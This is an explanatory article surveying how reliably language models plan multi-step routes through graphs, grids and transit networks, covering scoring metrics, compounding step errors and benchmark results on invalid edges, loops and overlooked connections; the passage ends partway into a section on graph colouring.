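# How reliably language models plan multi-step routes, and how often the routes contain invalid or looping steps

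## What counts as a valid route, and how tests score it

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can answer requests for directions, such as which trains to take across a city, how to get out of a maze, or which chain of links connects two entries in a database. The answer is a route plan, an ordered list of places, streets or turns. The model writes this list like any other text, and nothing in the process guarantees that each stop connects to the next. The plan may use streets that do not exist, pass through the same junction twice, or end before the destination.

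Conventional route planners do not make these mistakes. They search a stored map with algorithms dating from the 1950s onward, and their routes are as accurate as the map. Researchers still test language models on the task, partly because developers are using the models to control robots and software agents, and partly because routes are a good way to test planning. A route takes many steps, each step depends on the one before, and a short program can check them all. Published scores range from nearly perfect to zero, depending on the model, the size of the network, and what the researchers chose to count.

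### Networks and the algorithms that search them

Mathematicians describe a map of this kind as a graph, or network. It consists of nodes (junctions, stations, rooms) and edges, each of which joins two nodes. A directed edge allows travel in only one direction. A weighted edge has a number, such as a length or a travel time. A path follows edges from one node to another without visiting any node twice. The shortest path is the one with the smallest total weight, or the fewest edges if the edges have no weights.

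For example, a tram network might have seven stops, A to G, and eight two-way connections: A–B (3 minutes), A–C (2), B–D (5), C–D (3), C–E (6), D–F (4), E–G (5) and F–G (2). A passenger wants to get from A to G.

Breadth-first search explores the network in rounds. The first round reaches A's neighbours, B and C. The second reaches D and E, and the third F and G. The algorithm enters each stop at most once and records which stop it came from, so it can trace the route back from the goal: G from E, E from C, C from A. The result, A–C–E–G, has three edges, and no route has fewer. If the search runs out of new stops before it reaches the goal, no route exists. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, grade their test questions by lookahead, the number of such rounds it takes to tell which first step leads to the goal.

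Breadth-first search ignores travel times, but the algorithm Dijkstra (1959) published in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* takes them into account. It keeps the best time found so far for every stop and repeatedly settles the unsettled stop with the lowest time, which makes that time final. From A it settles C at 2 minutes, B at 3, D at 5 and E at 8, and by then it has found a 13-minute route to G through E. It then settles F at 9 and finds that the tram from F reaches G at 11, so the shortest route is A–C–D–F–G. A settled time can never improve, because any other route to that stop would have to pass through an unsettled stop that is already at least as far away, and no edge takes less than zero minutes. Both algorithms find a path whenever there is one.

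### Five answers to one question

A language model that receives the same tram network might give any of the following answers.

| Route plan from A to G | Steps on real connections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A–C–D–F–G | 4 of 4 | Shortest route, 11 minutes |
| A–C–E–G | 3 of 3 | Valid but longer, 13 minutes |
| A–C–D–G | 2 of 3 | Invalid edge: no tram runs from D to G |
| A–C–E–C–D–F–G | 6 of 6 | Loop: the route returns to C and takes 23 minutes |
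| A–C–D–F | 3 of 3 | Stops short, one stop before G |

A valid route starts and ends where the question asks and uses only edges that exist, even if it isn't the shortest, so the looping plan is valid. An invalid edge, which many papers call a hallucinated edge, is a step between two nodes that the network does not connect. In a directed network, it can be a real street taken the wrong way. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, an early study of eight models, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) identified invented edges, needlessly long routes and loops as the three main ways plans failed.

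These errors differ in how much damage they do. The loop in the example makes the passenger 12 minutes late. Anyone can remove it without looking at the map, by finding a node that occurs twice and deleting everything after its first occurrence up to and including the second. The next step still departs from the same node, so it still uses a real edge. In the example, this cuts out the detour to E and leaves A–C–D–F–G. An invalid edge leaves the passenger stuck at D and can't be repaired this way. Deleting the step from D to G leaves a gap, and filling it requires searching the map for a way from D to G, which in another network might be long or might not exist. A plan that stops short falls between the two, because the steps it gives are usable but the rest of the route still requires a search.

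A loop inside a finished plan also differs from endless circling, in which a model moves through a network one step at a time and never arrives. Removing the repeated stretches from a circling run does not produce a complete route, because the run never reaches the goal. Einarsson (2025), in *MazeEval*, had models walk through mazes one step at a time and ended a run if the model exceeded ten visits to the same cell or $3n^2$ moves in an $n \times n$ maze (300 moves in a ten-by-ten maze). Einarsson counted attempts to walk through a wall separately.

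### What the tests count

Suppose a test had drawn those five answers from one model. Four common measures would give four different scores.

Step validity is the share of single steps that use real edges, here 18 of 19, or 95%. The connectivity rate is the share of routes in which an edge joins every consecutive pair of places, even if the route goes to the wrong places. Only A–C–D–G fails, so the rate is 80%. Full-path accuracy is the share of questions for which the whole route is valid. The plan that stops short also fails this test, so the score is 60%. Optimality, the share of answers that give a shortest route, is 20%. All four figures accurately describe the same set of answers.

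The same spread appears in published results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TransitLM*, asked general-purpose models for public transport routes in four Chinese cities, and defined the connectivity rate over $N$ questions as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[(s_j^{(i)}, s_{j+1}^{(i)})\in\mathcal{E}\ \text{for every } j\right],$$

where $s_j^{(i)}$ is the $j$-th station of route $i$, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains every pair of stations that are neighbours on a line or linked by a transfer. The bracket is worth 1 if the condition holds for the whole route and 0 otherwise. By this measure GPT-5.4-pro scored 60.5%. But the formula does not look at where a route begins or ends. Of the connected routes, only 60.5% (the same figure by coincidence) had their first and last stations within a permitted distance of the places in the question, 3 km for a traveller on foot. That leaves about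 37% of all questions. Only 18.4% of the connected routes used exactly the lines and stations of the reference route, which comes to about 11% of all questions. This last number is too harsh as a measure of validity. The reference was the one route that a real user had chosen, and a different route that worked just as well counted as a miss.

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, report a wider gap between step validity and route accuracy. They trained a small model on routes through a simulated city, then asked it for routes between places they had held back. When those places had never appeared in the training routes, 94.84% of the model's steps followed legal roads, but none of its routes matched the true shortest path. When the training routes had linked the same places to others, the share of legal steps rose only to 96.07%, but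 83.63% of routes matched exactly. Routes ended about 10 km from the right place on average in the first case and about half a kilometre away in the second, an error that step validity barely reflects. A model can also predict single steps almost perfectly when it has learned a faulty map, as earlier models trained on Manhattan taxi rides did with the next turn, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

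Papers also define "accuracy" differently. Rameshkumar and colleagues count a valid route as a success even if a shorter one exists. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. Its scoring program extracts the path from the answer, checks whether it is feasible, and compares it with the best solution. It then labels the answer correct, suboptimal (feasible but not the best), hallucinatory (in the right format but impossible) or missing. "Accuracy" in its tables covers only the correct answers, and "feasibility" adds the suboptimal ones, so feasibility is the closer match to full-path accuracy.

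Tang and colleagues require the path itself, not just its length, because a model may guess the correct distance without having found a valid route. Yes-or-no questions such as "is there a path from X to Y?" are even easier to guess.

A low rate of invalid edges can also mislead. In tests by Rameshkumar and colleagues, the rate tended to fall as the problems got harder, because the models more often declared that there was no path or gave an incomplete one, and a missing route contains no invalid edges. Einarsson's efficiency measure, which compares the number of steps a model took with the shortest possible number, has a similar weakness. It covers only the mazes the model solved, so as mazes grow, the average is based on a smaller and easier selection of them.

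### How small errors add up

A model that gets nearly every step right can still get many routes wrong. If each step is valid with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ steps are valid with probability $p^n$. This is about 67% for $p = 0.98$ and 20 steps, and about 61% for $p = 0.99$ and 50 steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this effect snowballing errors: at an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is over 86%.

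Small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of route a model can complete. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that a model with step accuracy $p$ can take $\ln s / \ln p$ steps before its success rate falls to $s$. A model with 98% step accuracy has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9% to about 690.

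For real models, though, $p^n$ is only a rough guide, because the steps are not independent. Even if they were, it would give only the chance that a route is connected, and a connected route can still end in the wrong place.

Some steps in a route are harder than others. Bachmann and Nagarajan study a network in which several arms lead away from a start node and only one reaches the goal. The model has to choose the right arm at the first step, but every later node has a single onward edge, which the model can copy from the list in its prompt. With two arms, a model that guesses the first step and copies the rest has an average step accuracy of 97.5% on a 20-step route and 99.5% on a 100-step route, yet it fails half the time on both. Raising the average step accuracy to the power of the number of steps would predict a success rate of about 60%.

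Whole questions also differ in difficulty. If a model makes no errors on half of the 20-step routes in a test and gets 96% of steps right on the other half, its average step accuracy is 98%. It would get 72% of the routes entirely right, rather than the 67% expected if every step had the same 98% chance of being right, because all its errors fall in half of the routes.

Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns, and altered the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, though accuracy had fallen by then even when the record had no errors. This task did not involve routes, but Rameshkumar and colleagues saw errors occur together in route-finding too. They read the written reasoning behind 20 wrong paths from DeepSeek-R1,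 and in 11 of them the model had both overlooked an existing edge and invented a nonexistent one.

Finally, the formula assumes that any error ruins the route, but a model that checks its work may notice a bad step and go back. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a separate program could do the checking and backtracking. Predictions for long routes based on the success rate on short ones are therefore unreliable, and can be too high or too low.

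### What the model has to work with

An error means different things depending on how the model gets the network. In many tests, researchers list all the edges in the prompt, such as (5, 3), (3, 6), (5, 4), and ask for a path from 5 to 6. An invalid edge then means the model misread the list or lost track. In other tests, the model has to recall the network from training. Guo and colleagues gave general-purpose models a start, a destination and the name of a city, but no map. An invalid edge there may mean only that the model never learned that part of the network. In Einarsson's mazes, the model discovers the network step by step. It receives its position, the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, the location of the goal and a record of where it has been. Even a perfect explorer will enter dead ends and turn back, so some repetition is not an error.

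Models also differ in whether they reason at length before answering. A chat model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, answers without a long trained reasoning stage. Unless the user asks it to work through the problem first, it commits to the first step of a route as soon as it begins to write. A reasoning model, such as o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1, first writes out long reasoning, in which it can try a branch and drop it. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so comparing the two helps show what this training adds.

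Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task. For routes, each example pairs a question with a good answer. Guo and colleagues used 30,000 such examples for each of their tasks, after a longer stage of training on nearly 13 million records of route searches from the navigation company Amap. This kind of training makes the model memorize a particular route network, and its skill on that network may not carry over to another.

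External search leaves the path-finding or the checking to a conventional algorithm or routing engine outside the model. In the simplest arrangement, the model only turns a plain-language request into a start and a goal, and the engine finds the route. A method called LLM-A\* combines the two more closely by feeding hints from the model into A\*, an algorithm related to Dijkstra's that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to search next. Guo and colleagues note that LLM-A\* still requires the network as input, so it cannot help when no map is available.

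## Tests of chat models on small networks written out in the prompt

From 2023 to 2025, researchers ran tests in which the prompt described the whole network and the model had to answer with a complete route. Nearly all the models were chat models that their developers have since replaced, so the results do not describe current models. The tests are still useful for studying errors, because the prompt included every connection, and a wrong route could not be due only to missing information about the network.

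### Planning with a map the model could recite

CogEval is based on experiments about how people and animals plan. Momennejad and colleagues took layouts that human participants had explored as images or videos and turned them into text, partly to avoid questions the models might have seen in training. One prompt describes a lobby with two doors. The first leads through rooms 1 and 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and the second leads through rooms 2 and 4 to room 6, which holds $50. The model has to choose a door. Follow-up prompts moved the money, swapped connections or blocked a door.

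The tests used six layouts of 7 to 21 nodes: two lines, a tree, and three "community graphs", in which only a few links connect tight clusters of nodes. The nodes could be rooms, people or objects. The eight models ranged from GPT-4 to the small open model Alpaca-7B.

Scores fell as the goal moved further away. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step from the start, 0.82 at two steps and 0.55 at three. On another set of questions, with paths up to the longest in each graph, GPT-4 averaged 0.47, GPT-3.5 0.31 and LLaMA-13B 0.06. These scores don't measure how often the models gave valid routes, because some prompts, like the one about the lobby, require only the first room as an answer, and a guess between two doors is right half the time.

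The invented edges, needless detours and loops appeared in the community graphs. Momennejad and colleagues give three examples, one of which contains both a loop and invented edges, but do not report how often these errors occurred. The closest figure they give is a success rate for finding the shortest path to a node one cluster away. GPT-4 failed in all 30 runs at temperature 0 and succeeded in at most 10% of runs at higher temperatures. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.) The 30 failures are weaker evidence than 30 independent failures would be, because a model gives almost the same answer every time at temperature 0.

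The models could, however, list the connected pairs of rooms well when asked. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models could retrieve a route the prompt already spelled out, but could not assemble one from single connections. In support, they note that models often did worse on a 15-node graph with three clusters than on a 16-node graph with four clusters and better links between them, so size alone does not explain the failures.

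Some of the errors may also have come from misreading the network, at least in denser ones. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to convert a list of edges into a list of each node's neighbours, a task that requires no planning. The conversion was fully correct for 94% of graphs averaging about 11 nodes and 34 edges, but for only 50% of graphs averaging about 20 nodes and 110 edges. Models sometimes omitted edges or invented them. A single error among 110 edges counted as a failure, which is a strict standard, but a single missing edge can also be enough to spoil a route.

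In a supplementary experiment, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a graph of three blocks with five nodes each, and added edges within the blocks until every node in a block was joined to every other. They asked GPT-4 to sort the nodes into communities and compared its grouping with that of a standard algorithm. GPT-4 did better as the blocks became denser. This suggests that it had trouble with structure beyond a node's immediate neighbours, which would also hinder planning. But the task didn't involve finding routes, so it provides no counts of invalid edges or loops and is only indirect evidence about planning.

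### Failure rates as networks grew

In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a much larger test, NLGraph, from random graphs. For each graph, a program chose the number of nodes and joined each pair with a fixed probability. The full set has 29,370 problems in eight tasks, and the researchers used a standard set of 5,902. Its shortest-path questions use weighted edges and include 180 questions on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and 200 on graphs of 11 to 20.

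The main results are for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. Given only the question, it found the shortest path in 29.4% of the smaller graphs and 21.0% of the larger ones. Picking a valid path at random would have scored 6% to 7%. When the prompt included five solved examples with their reasoning written out, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, the model's accuracy rose to 63.9% on the smaller graphs and 29.5% on the larger ones.

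These scores count only optimal routes, but Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit. A valid route earned $1/r$, where $r$ is its rank among all possible routes from shortest to longest, and an invalid route earned nothing. No route can earn more than 1, so the average credit is a lower bound on the share of valid routes. With worked examples, at least 77% of routes on the smaller graphs and 36% on the larger ones were valid, and the true shares could be much higher.

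The main score may also have required more than a shortest path, perhaps the correct total length, which the question also asked for. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the model scored 8.9% on the smaller graphs, but its partial credit averaged 62.4%. If only 8.9% of its paths had been optimal, that average could not have exceeded about 54%, because each of the other paths could earn at most half a point. Whatever the reason, the low scores don't measure how often routes were invalid. Reasoning models have since scored almost perfectly on NLGraph.

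GraphArena's four labels distinguish the outcomes more clearly. For its shortest-path task, Tang and colleagues took 1,000 small pieces of DBpedia, a network of facts extracted from Wikipedia, and asked for the path with the fewest edges. GPT-4o's answers divided as follows.

| Outcome | 4 to 19 nodes | 20 to 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.2% | 72.0% |
| Suboptimal | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Hallucinatory | 8.6% | 19.2% |
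| Missing | 0% | 2.0% |

When GPT-4o failed, its route was usually impossible rather than too long. In another set of results for the same task, the hallucination rates were 7.8% and 22.4%, so differences of two or three points mean little. On random graphs of similar size, the rates were 2.0% and 14.6%, which suggests that tests built only on random graphs, like NLGraph, overstate how reliable models are on real networks.

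GraphArena's other path task is to find the diameter of a graph, the longest of all the shortest paths between pairs of nodes. GPT-4o's hallucination rate on this task rose from 16% at 5 nodes to more than 80% at 30 nodes. But GraphArena counts an answer as feasible only if it is a shortest path between its two ends, so a longer route made entirely of real edges would count as a hallucination. The 80% figure may therefore overstate how often GPT-4o invented connections.

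Smaller models failed far more often. Tang and colleagues report hallucination rates averaged over four tasks, the two path tasks and two that do not ask for a route. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 13.4% on small graphs and 29.5% on large ones, while Llama 3 8B's was 53.9% and 78.2%.

### Right answers with wrong paths

A model can correctly say that a route exists and still give an invalid one. Dai and colleagues asked models whether two nodes were connected and, if they answered yes, to write out a path. There were 50 questions for each path length at each level of difficulty. On the hardest undirected graphs, with nodes five edges apart and the edges listed in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered yes to 90% of the questions but gave a valid path for only 58%, so 16 of its 45 correct answers came with an invalid path. Llama 3 70B answered yes to 94% and gave a valid path for 42%.

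Performance was worse when no path existed. When the two nodes lay in separate parts of the graph, GPT-4 answered "no path" to only about a third of the hardest questions. Any path it gave for the others must have contained at least one invalid edge, since no real edges join the two parts. GPT-4 did much better when one of the nodes had no connections. Such a node never appears in the list of edges, and Dai and colleagues suspect that the models treated any unlisted node as isolated.

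Wang and colleagues tested whether models use another shortcut, counting how often nodes are mentioned instead of tracing a path. This could work because well-connected nodes come up often in the prompt and are also more likely to be linked to each other. They made graphs out of separate chains and asked whether the two ends of one chain, each mentioned only once, were connected. Given worked examples, text-davinci-003 scored 85% on ordinary questions and 41% on these. In the opposite test, the two nodes were often mentioned but lay in different dense clusters, and accuracy stayed at 85%.

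The drop on chains fits the idea of counting mentions, but it could have other causes. The chain questions may also have required longer paths, because the two ends of a chain are its most distant nodes. And since the answer to every chain question was "yes", a model biased toward answering "no" would fail most of them. When the prompt called for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, the pattern reversed, with scores of 92.5% on chains and 52.5% on clusters, as would be expected from a bias toward "yes". Scores on yes-or-no questions therefore depend partly on whether the prompt biases the model toward "yes" or "no".

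### How the description of the network changed scores

The same network can be written in a prompt in several forms. An edge list gives one connection at a time. An adjacency list gives each node followed by all its neighbours. An adjacency matrix is a table of ones and zeros with a row and a column for every node. The choice of form changed how well chat models did, although it makes no difference to the answer a search algorithm gives.

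In *Talk like a Graph*, a 2023 study of basic graph questions, accuracy at listing a single node's neighbours was 19.8% with one wording and 53.8% with another. The study does not test routes, but every route search involves repeatedly finding a node's neighbours.

The adjacency list had a modest advantage over the edge list on long paths. In the five-edge questions from Dai and colleagues, it raised GPT-4's share of valid paths from 58% to 76%. They attribute this to the adjacency list putting all of a node's neighbours in one place, whereas with an edge list the model has to look through the whole list at each step. The edge list did better when no path existed. In their shortest-path test on unweighted, undirected graphs, GPT-4 correctly answered 61% of the questions about nodes in unconnected parts of the graph with the edge list and 46% with the adjacency list.

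GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in GraphArena. On the larger graphs, 19.2% of its shortest-path answers were hallucinatory with an edge list and 16.6% with an adjacency list. The rate rose to 43.6% with a matrix. Tang and colleagues point out that a matrix of a sparse graph is mostly redundant because it has an entry for every unconnected pair of nodes.

The way nodes were named also affected accuracy. Dai and colleagues took connections between words from WN18RR, a knowledge graph, and labelled the nodes with either ID numbers or the words themselves. For directly connected nodes in an edge list, GPT-4 gave a valid path 64% of the time with numbers and 97% with words. The words may have helped because the model had learned in training how they were related. They helped little with long paths. When the nodes were more than five edges apart, GPT-4 answered yes to 92% of the questions about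 whether they were connected, using words in an edge list, but only 5% of its answers included a valid path.

Weights and one-way edges, which often occur together in street and transit networks, made the task harder. Given an adjacency list and two nodes five edges apart, GPT-4 found the shortest path in 88% of unweighted undirected graphs, 54% of weighted undirected graphs, and 40% of weighted graphs with one-way edges.

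### Grids with obstacles

A prompt can describe a large network without listing its edges if the network is a grid. *GridRoute* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used square grids of 10, 20 and 30 cells a side, with two to four square obstacles. The model had to write a list of coordinates from start to goal, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right.

They sorted failures into five types: a step of the wrong length (such as a diagonal move), a path through an obstacle, a path off the map, an empty answer, and a wrong start or end. The first three are kinds of invalid edge, in the terms used for other networks. Illegal moves and wrong endpoints were much rarer in larger models, and most of the remaining failures were paths through obstacles.

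The table gives the share of routes that reached the goal without breaking a rule, first with a plain request and then with a prompt that described Dijkstra's algorithm. Each table entry lists the results for the 10-, 20- and 30-cell grids in that order.

| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt describing Dijkstra's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48%, 25%, 13% | 57%, 33%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63%, 52%, 64% | 64%, 51%, 59% |
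| Qwen2.5-72B | 72%, 61%, 57% | 78%, 62%, 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69%, 57%, 54% | 67%, 52%, 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48%, 26%, 11% | 81%, 69%, 73% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76%, 61%, 62% | 78%, 66%, 50% |

Li and colleagues conclude that map size affects performance more than model size does, but this holds only among the larger models. On the largest grid with the plain prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded almost five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. This 51-point gap is wider than either model's drop from the smallest grid to the largest. Above 32 billion parameters, extra size made little consistent difference. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the open models, did worst of all on the largest grid with the plain prompt.

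*GridRoute* has no category for loops, because a route that doubles back can still reach the goal legally. But a looping route is never the shortest, so the share of answers that were valid but not optimal is the maximum share that could be valid routes with loops. With a chain-of-thought prompt on the smallest grid, GPT-4 Turbo produced valid routes for 84% of the questions and optimal ones for 77%. At most 7% of its answers were therefore valid routes with loops, and some of that 7% probably took detours without looping. For Qwen2.5-32B with the plain prompt, the maximum was 18%. *GridRoute* does not count loops in invalid routes, and neither do CogEval, NLGraph and GraphArena.

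### Telling the model how to search

Reminding a model of the steps of a search algorithm might help it carry them out, but the results were mixed. In *GridRoute*, the prompt that described Dijkstra's algorithm raised the six models' average success rate on the largest grid from 44% to 56%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeepSeek-V3. Only 19% of its answers on that grid were continuous routes from start to goal with the plain prompt, compared with all of them with the algorithm prompt. The average success rate of the other five models rose only from 50% to 52%.

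Even this gain may not come from the algorithm, because the longer prompt also explained how to tell whether a cell lies inside an obstacle, and the plain prompt did not. A prompt with the same explanation and two solved examples, but no algorithm, did about as well, averaging 55% on the largest grid. All the prompts told the model to return only the path, so it could not work through the algorithm in writing. Describing an algorithm could also make the results worse. When the prompt described depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before backing up, GPT-4 Turbo gave a continuous route in at most 3% of cases on any grid.

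Earlier attempts had produced similarly small effects. Wang and colleagues added a description of depth-first search to their worked examples, and accuracy on shortest paths did not improve. The choice was odd because depth-first search does not guarantee the shortest path. A single sentence telling the model to construct the graph first raised accuracy from 63.9% to 67.8% on the smaller graphs and from 29.5% to 33.5% on the larger ones. In CogEval, describing breadth-first search helped GPT-4 find paths within a cluster, but it helped only slightly with paths to the next cluster, and only at one temperature setting. Dai and colleagues found that the same algorithm raised GPT-4's overall score on named nodes, mostly because the model more often correctly identified that a one-way connection did not run in the direction asked. With an adjacency list, the rate of valid paths of more than five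 edges stayed at 3%.

Tang and colleagues got larger improvements from methods other than changing the prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 10,000 more GraphArena problems, and its average hallucination rate on the four tasks fell from 62.9% to 9.4% on small graphs, but only from 73.4% to 39.5% on large ones. They also had GPT-4o write and run a program instead of answering directly. This cut GPT-4o's hallucination rate on large graphs from 37.3% to 23.0% but raised it on small graphs from 13.4% to 18.9%, probably because the model made mistakes copying the graph from the text or writing the code.

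### The limits of small tests

The networks written out in these prompts had at most about 50 nodes. *GridRoute*'s largest map has 900 cells, but a few rectangles describe it completely, so the model never has to find one connection among hundreds. A city's transit network can have hundreds of stations with irregular links between them. Error rates generally rose with network size in these tests, but results from 5 to 50 nodes do not show how steeply errors would increase in larger networks, or whether they would increase the same way for a model with room to reason. The tests also do not show how a model would behave if it moved one step at a time and could see where each move had taken it.

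## Tests of reasoning models on large networks

Reasoning models rarely fail on small networks where chat models often do. Rameshkumar and colleagues reran the hardest connectivity questions from NLGraph, which use random graphs of at least 26 nodes, but required models to write out the whole path. The original questions asked only whether a path existed, and text-davinci-003 answered between 63% and 83% of them correctly, depending on the prompt. In the rerun, GPT-4o gave a valid path for 75% of the questions, DeepSeek-V3 for 79%, DeepSeek-R1 for 96% and OpenAI's o3-mini for 99%. Most of the 17-point gap between V3 and R1 probably comes from R1's training in reasoning.

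### Lookahead as a measure of difficulty

These scores are weak evidence about long routes, because paths in such dense random graphs are very short. For a random graph with $N$ nodes, in which each pair is joined with probability $p$, the average path length is approximately

$$\frac{\ln N - \gamma}{\ln (pN)} + \frac{1}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. With 26 nodes and a probability of 0.3, the lowest values in NLGraph's hard set, the formula gives 1.8 edges. A typical answer therefore has one or two steps.

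The number of edges on a route is also a poor measure of difficulty, because even on a long route the model has nothing to decide if every node has a single onward edge. Lookahead measures how many rounds of breadth-first search the model needs before it can choose its first step. Suppose a network has the one-way edges 5→4, 5→3, 4→1 and 3→6, and the question asks for a path from 5 to 6. The first round reaches nodes 4 and 3, either of which could be on the route. The second reaches 1 and 6, which shows that the route starts with 3, so the lookahead is 2. Without the edge 5→4, the only possible first step would be to 3, and the lookahead would be 1. A ten-edge route can also have a lookahead of 2 if its only wrong turn is a dead end one edge long, because only the right branch is left by the second round.

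To produce large lookaheads, Rameshkumar and colleagues began each network with a single path from the start to the goal and several other branches of about the same length leaving the same start. Their program then adds more nodes and edges at random, undoes any addition that would lower the lookahead, and shuffles the node numbers so that the numbering doesn't reveal the route. Their test, the Deep Reasoning Dataset or DeepRD, covers lookaheads from 2 to 800 with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches. It has ten networks for each combination, and the goal can be reached in all of them.

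The networks soon become far larger than NLGraph's. For a lookahead of 100, a network needs at least 201 nodes if it has two branches and at least 1,601 if it has sixteen.

### Where accuracy collapsed

Every model's full-path accuracy on DeepRD dropped steeply to zero or close to it. The chat models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, failed first. The accuracy of the reasoning models, R1 and o3-mini, dropped at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more branches. Rameshkumar and colleagues could afford to run the full o3 model only on a small part of the test, at lookaheads of 300 and 512. There, o3 scored 10% on networks with two branches and zero on all the others.

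They describe the drop as abrupt and conclude that the models do not generalize beyond the difficulty of their training examples. But a constant error rate per edge would also produce a steep drop. At 99% accuracy per edge, a model would complete 37% of routes at a lookahead of 100 and less than 1% at 500. With only ten networks per setting, the accuracy scores alone can't distinguish a constant error rate from a sudden breakdown.

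A chain is a network with no branches, so the model only has to find each next edge in the list, without choosing between routes or backtracking. The chains tested had from 2 to 1,536 edges. All the models did better on them than on networks with two branches, but they still failed on long chains. When the prompt listed the edges in the order of travel, every model was nearly perfect, so the models could write out a very long route if they could copy it from the list. Finding each edge in a shuffled list therefore seems to have been a large part of the difficulty, even without branches to search.

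A second version of the test described the same networks in sentences such as "If someone is a cat, then they are a mammal", but with invented words in place of "cat" and "mammal". The model had to give only the next step in a proof, which is the same as the first step of a route. R1 and o3 started to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64, much lower than with lists of number pairs. Part of the reason may be that the sentences take much more text to describe the same network.

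A model can also score above zero on this version by guessing the next step. Accuracy levelled off at around a half with two branches and around a quarter with four, as it would with random guessing. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy of any model, but its answers averaged fewer than ten tokens, and Rameshkumar and colleagues suspect that it guessed more often than the others. Guessing doesn't raise scores on whole routes, because the chance of guessing 100 edges in a row correctly is negligible.

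Most questions about real networks are much easier than the hardest ones in DeepRD. Rameshkumar and colleagues computed lookaheads between pairs of nodes in large datasets, including citation networks, knowledge graphs and maps of biomedical interactions. A lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile both in ogbl-wikikg2, a large knowledge graph, and in a pool of 24 other datasets. The number of branches was a more common problem. A quarter of nodes had about seven or more outgoing edges, and some datasets had nodes with thousands. Few metro trips have close to 100 stops, but a drive across a large city can pass more than 100 junctions.

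DeepRD cannot measure loops because its networks are directed and acyclic. Following their edges never leads back to a node already visited, so a route can return to a node only by using an edge that does not exist.

### Overlooked edges and invented edges

In some settings, more than half of the chat models' answers on DeepRD contained at least one invented edge. Reasoning models invented edges much less often. On branching networks, the rate of invented edges was high at small lookaheads, fell to almost zero at medium ones, where models often gave up or returned only part of a route, and rose again at the largest. On chains, the rate stayed near zero up to moderate lengths and then rose sharply.

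Besides inventing edges in its final answer, a model can miss edges that exist. Rameshkumar and colleagues looked for both errors in the written reasoning of R1, the only reasoning model they tested whose reasoning they could read. On networks with lookaheads of at least 300, they examined 20 cases in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path and 20 in which it gave a wrong path.

| Error in R1's reasoning | 20 false "no path" answers | 20 wrong paths |
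|---|---|---|
| Overlooked an edge partway along | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked an edge leaving the start | 5 | 3 |
| Invented an edge | 2 | 16 |

Some answers contained more than one error, so the columns add up to more than 20. In one case, R1 searched for edges that start at node 220, found one leading to node 723, and wrote "That's the only one with 220 as the start", although the list contained another.

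A single overlooked edge can lead R1 to the wrong answer. Suppose the right branch has 300 edges and R1 overlooks the fortieth. It treats the branch as a dead end, turns to another branch and follows that one correctly to its end. The goal isn't there, so it reports that no path exists. The overlooked edge is its only mistake, and each later step follows logically from the ones before. Rameshkumar and colleagues compare this to the "propagation errors" that Dziri and colleagues described in 2023, in which a model computes correctly from a value it got wrong earlier.

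The same slip can lead to an invented edge. Only one path joins the start to the goal, so once R1 has dismissed the right branch, any complete route it gives must include an invented edge. This may explain why the two errors so often occurred together in the wrong paths.

Most street and transit networks offer several ways to reach a place, so overlooking an edge would do less damage there. In the seven-stop tram network, a passenger who overlooks the line from A to C can still reach G through B and D, only a minute later. Missing an edge is therefore more likely to ruin a route in DeepRD than in a real city, while an invented edge makes a route invalid in both. The counts also come from 40 answers by one model, all on very hard networks, and the mix of errors may differ on easier ones.

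### Invented edges in a task without routes

Reasoning models also invent edges when the network is very small and the task doesn't involve routes. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six reasoning models, some at several levels of reasoning effort, on graph coloring. In this task, the model has to give each node one of a fixed number of colors so that no two joined nodes have the same color, or say that this is impossible. The main test used 500 graphs, each with 8 nodes and 14 to 23 edges, and allowed four colors. Each graph was described in two ways, one about numbered nodes and the other about friends who don't want to wear the same color shirt. Each model received each version five times.

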